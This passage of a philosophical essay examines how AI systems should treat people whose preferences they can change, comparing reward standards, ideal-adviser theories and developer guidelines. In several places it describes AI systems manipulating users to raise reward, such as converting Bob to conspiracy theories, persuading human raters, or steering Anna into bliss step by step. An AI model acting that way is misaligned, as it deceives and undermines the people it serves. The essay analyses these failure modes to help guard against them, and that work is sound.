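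| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna before treatment | 8 | 3 |
| Anna after treatment | 2 | 10 |

If the original Anna decides, the machine should leave her alone, since she rates her projects 8 and bliss 3. If each life is rated by the Anna who would live it, bliss scores higher, 10 to 8. If both Annas have to agree, the machine does nothing, because the original Anna objects to the treatment.

The machine in this example already knows everything Anna wants and would come to want, so it can't determine which rating to use by learning more about her preferences. An assistance game doesn't help either, because it fixes the person's preferences before play begins.

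### Eight standards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It has four main parts:

- s is the state of the world.
- θ is the person's state of mind, including the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge things.
- a is the machine's action, which can change both s and θ.
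- R_θ gives the rating that a person in state of mind θ would assign to each step.

Anna has two possible states of mind, so there are two versions of R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. The designer then has to decide which ratings the machine should add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. The table applies them to Anna, assuming she would keep her original outlook if the machine did nothing.

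| Standard | Whose ratings count | Result for Anna | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No treatment | Can lock in early mistakes |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | Treatment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for the whole period | Treatment | Ignores earlier objections |
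| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the machine | No treatment | Gives up on improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they develop | No treatment | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The present person, for the next step only | No treatment | Overlooks later harm |
| Privileged | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose it |
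| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach, each with a veto | No treatment | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward is perhaps the most natural choice, since the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Carroll and colleagues test it with an example in which an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob gives each step 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one converts him, and he then gives each further one 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the system converts him.

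They also prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but can't go back. A machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's long-run average rating would be higher with it than without it. Suppose Anna rates each year of her life, and she hates the idea of treatment so much that she gives its first year −100. After that year, bliss is 108 points behind her projects, but it gains 2 points a year, so it catches up after another 54 years. A superintelligence that could keep her alive for a thousand years would therefore treat her.

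Anna might try to prevent this by giving the first year −10,000. But the blissful Anna could respond by raising her own ratings, and the original Anna could then lower hers again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Adding up the ratings makes sense only if a point means the same to both Annas, and neither the numbers nor the machine's intelligence can establish that.

Final reward gives the machine even more freedom, because only Anna's opinion at the end counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this standard, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore raise its rating by persuading the rater, not only by answering well.

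Relying on the initial self's preferences rules out Anna's treatment, but it can also hold people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user starts out approving of his unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage that thinking, even if he would soon have begun to doubt it. This standard can also lead a machine to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

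A machine that plans only one step ahead can't run a long campaign to change anyone, but some harmful influence takes only one step. A sensational headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later. Planning further ahead helps here because the machine can predict the loss of trust. In Bob's case, though, it makes the manipulation worthwhile. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by choosing how far ahead the machine should plan.

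ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious standard. The machine may act only if the person would judge the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing, whichever state of mind they could reach. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that can't be improved from the viewpoint of one state of mind without becoming worse from that of another. It could still treat Anna if she had rated bliss 9 beforehand, because she would then prefer the treatment both before and after receiving it.

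But ParetoUD depends heavily on where the person starts. If Anna is already in bliss and would stay there if the machine did nothing, the blissful Anna can veto any attempt to bring her back. Before the treatment, the same rule protected her from it, and neither Anna's ratings have changed since. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this standard would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They also argue that a system people use every day can't avoid influencing them. Even asking a question has an effect. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when doctors describe it by its survival rate than by its death rate, so the wording a machine chose when asking Anna about bliss could affect her answer.

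### The same numbers for a welcome change

Suppose the two lives are a life on heroin and a life without it. Paul, who has no wish to stop, rates them 8 and 3. After treatment for his addiction, he would rate them 2 and 10. These ratings are the same as Anna's, but many people who would protect Anna from the machine would want it to help Paul.

Carroll and colleagues make this point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but after exercising she will be glad of it and want more. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same ratings as Bob, so any rule based only on the ratings must treat them alike. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no such rule can get both cases right.

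One reply is that the model leaves out something important, and a fuller description would separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that this might be true in principle but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information. The comparison still indicates what is missing. People who approve of Paul's recovery usually say that heroin had distorted his judgement and treatment restored it. They are judging how each state of mind came about, which the ratings don't record.

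Not everyone will agree about Diana or even Paul. Diana may really want an evening on the sofa, and many people think an adult in Paul's position has a right to refuse treatment. A rule that a machine may never change a competent adult who objects would protect Anna but would leave Paul as he is. That trade-off is reasonable if the machine's judgement is doubtful, because Paul can change his mind next year, while Anna probably couldn't change hers once she was in permanent bliss.

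However, a machine could satisfy that rule by changing Anna gradually. It could offer her a small improvement in mood, and once she accepts, a slightly larger one looks attractive. After twenty such offers she might be in permanent bliss, having agreed to every step, although the original Anna would have refused the result. Requiring the original Anna to approve the whole path would prevent this, but it would also prevent much of growing up, since a ten-year-old might be appalled by the tastes of the adult she will become.

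### Whether a well-informed adviser would choose bliss

A promising way to separate Paul from Anna is to ask what each would want after careful reflection. Philosophers have developed this idea into ideal-adviser theories. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him worse, or that clear fluids would help. On Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie depends on what a fully informed and rational version of him would want the actual Lonnie to want. This idealised Lonnie advises someone in the actual Lonnie's condition, though he isn't ill himself and needn't be thirsty.

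This works well for mistakes of fact, and it may work for Paul, whose informed self would know how the drug affects him and what he is losing. It's harder to apply to bliss because people disagree about what an adviser would need to know.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel explains why it is hard for an adviser to compare two lives. She has to know what each is like for the person living it, and a description may not be enough. But if she lives one life and then the other, her memory of the first may change how she experiences the second. For example, someone who had already lived in the outside world couldn't experience Amish life in the same way as an Amish person who knows little of that world. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end, but Sobel doubts that she could fairly weigh so many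 memories recovered at once. He also suggests that an adviser who had enjoyed a far better existence might see an ordinary life as people now see severe brain damage, and might think her actual self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can appreciate depends partly on their temperament. A restless, ambitious woman may be unable to see what is good about a quiet life, however many facts she learns. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would need traits that this woman lacks, and it's unclear why she should take advice from someone so different.

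Three possible advisers for Anna show how much these objections matter:

- One knows every fact about bliss but has never felt it. A hedonist will say that she is missing the most important information.
- Another is in bliss while she gives her advice. She will probably recommend it, but the treatment may have caused her recommendation in the same way that it caused the rating of 10.
- A third has spent time in bliss, returned to her ordinary state and kept her memories. She is the best placed of the three, because she knows something about both lives and isn't under the influence of the treatment.

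Even the third adviser may be wrong. She may remember bliss only faintly and so undervalue it. Or the experience may have left her with a craving, which would be a bad reason to recommend bliss. If she returns to her projects and finds them dull, she may have learned that they never mattered much, or bliss may have damaged her ability to enjoy them. She might also reach a different verdict if she had experienced bliss before the projects.

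Older theories are meant to exclude such distortions by specifying the judge's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues quote Richard Brandt's 1959 account of an ideal observer, who is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, "in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal". This would presumably exclude an adviser who was still in bliss, but it assumes that the ordinary human mood is the right one for making judgements, and a defender of bliss can reasonably ask why. People with severe depression also judge their lives from the mood they are in, and few others would tell them to trust that mood just because they are used to it.

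So reflection might lead Anna to choose bliss, refuse it or give different answers depending on how she reflects. Nobody has tested this, because nobody can yet offer the experience. The nearest case is the German patient with the brain stimulator. Much like the third adviser, he remembered the stronger settings, and he asked for only a little more happiness. But he had spent only minutes at those settings.

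The third adviser suggests a useful test, in which Anna would try bliss for a limited time. If her approval ended with the treatment, it was probably just an effect of the treatment. If she still approved months later, without any craving, that would be better evidence that she had learned something. Anna would have to agree to the trial and her brain would have to recover fully, and the test would be worthless if the machine could adjust her afterward.

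Designers must still decide how long the trial should last and what counts as recovery, so a sceptic may say that this only postpones the problem. But people can agree on a minimum wait and an independent examination without agreeing on what makes a life good. These safeguards would at least catch the crudest cases, in which the approval ends when the drug wears off.

### What newer proposals would forbid

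Several researchers would give the machine rules about how it may change people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors accept that informed preferences are a good guide when people change their minds because they learn something. They think the method fails for deeper changes, such as when someone adapts to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or deliberately takes up a new way of life. The later preferences are then different from the earlier ones but no better informed. Averaging the views of Anna's past, present and future selves would require deciding how much weight to give each, and it would treat her as several people rather than one.

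Zhi-Xuan and co-authors would have a general-purpose AI follow the standards of a good assistant. It would be unsure what a person wants and wouldn't assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. When two options are hard to compare, it would help the person make an informed choice without trying to pick the best one for them. It would let their values grow, without manipulating or restricting them, and it would respect other people's values too. Such an assistant could tell Anna about bliss but couldn't impose it on her. It could tell Paul about treatment and try to dissuade him from harming himself. They leave it to society to decide which kinds of change are acceptable, so their proposal doesn't include a test for telling growth from manipulation.

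Zhi-Xuan and co-authors also describe a way to remove one motive for manipulation. Suppose a machine gets 5 points for carrying out a difficult request and 9 for an easy one. If it adds up its points over time, it has a reason to persuade people to make easy requests, and "keep me in bliss" might be the easiest of all. They suggest a machine that can rank outcomes only for a given sequence of requests. It would prefer a good answer to a bad one, but it would have no preference between a world in which Anna asks for help with her projects and one in which she asks for bliss, so it would gain nothing by changing what she asks for. They admit that engineers don't yet know how to build such preferences into large systems. The machine could also still change her by accident, because it would have no reason to avoid doing so.

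Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want machines to represent the reasons behind people's preferences. If someone ranks her career above her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure, but a record of her reasons would show which. They add that a list of preferences would make the abolition of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste, although people came to reject slavery because of arguments about human dignity. They call such representations of reasons "thick models of value" and hope to use them to distinguish changes in preference that people would endorse after reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation.

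This is probably the best explanation of the difference between Anna and Paul. Suppose Anna wants to teach her brother to read because he needs the help. After the treatment she no longer cares, but he still can't read, and she has learned nothing that undermines her original reason. Paul, by contrast, may come to see that heroin was keeping him from his children, which was already true when he was taking it. A machine could rule out changes that remove a person's concern without undermining the reason for it.

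A hedonist could reply that Anna has learned how good bliss feels, and that this is also a reason. If designers count the feeling as a reason, a thick model will allow the treatment, and if they don't, they have rejected a hedonist's central claim. Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about informed preferences, where designers have to use outside judgements to decide what counts as "full information". Thick models make such judgements easier to see and argue about, but designers still have to make them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical so far.

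Kanwal and Tran divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. In their proposal, a system would try to improve the person's well-being within limits based on what they call meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how a system may change them.

One limit is on conflict between the layers. The machine measures how strongly they disagree at each moment and keeps the total over time below a chosen maximum. This would discourage apps that tempt someone to scroll all night when she wants to be a good teacher in the morning. But the bliss treatment could easily pass this test by giving Anna the same simple wish in all four layers, so that they never disagreed again. Some people's layers also conflict for good reasons, as when a soldier begins to doubt a war, and a machine that kept such conflict low might discourage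 the doubt.

Another limit requires the person to endorse the whole course of events when looking back from the end. This protects people from changes they will regret, and it would allow Paul's treatment. But it has the same weakness as the final-reward standard. The person who looks back is the one the machine has produced, so the blissful Anna would endorse her treatment, rating it a 10.

Kanwal and Tran also want changes to rest on sound beliefs, to leave people with more power over their lives and to stay within bounds that prevent manipulation. The judgment in Anna's case would depend mostly on these requirements. A cap on how far preferences may move wouldn't distinguish her case from Paul's, because their ratings move by the same amounts. A rule that favours keeping people's options open would work better, since it would count against permanent bliss and in favour of freeing Paul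 from a drug. But it would also count against any irreversible choice, including some that people make gladly, such as having a child.

### What developers tell their systems

Developers have already had to write rules for milder versions of this problem. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, but accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. If the person has said they want to improve their own skills, Claude should take that into account. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it should provide it while caring that they have other people to turn to.

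OpenAI has similar rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The models should not flatter users or simply agree with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages the models from promoting isolation or emotional reliance on the AI.

Such rules express an intention, but a model trained on them may not follow them reliably. Edelman and colleagues list the Model Spec as an example of values written as plain text, which leaves the model to interpret the words. The phrase "on reflection" is clear enough when someone asks for code, but less clear when someone has talked to an AI companion every day for five years and sincerely endorses the arrangement, partly because of those conversations.

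Carroll and colleagues describe an everyday conflict of this kind. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. A sensible assistant might remind her of her earlier instruction and order the burger if she insists, or hold her to a waiting period she agreed to in advance. Either policy will sometimes be wrong, but Alice can reconsider at her next meal, unlike Anna in permanent bliss.
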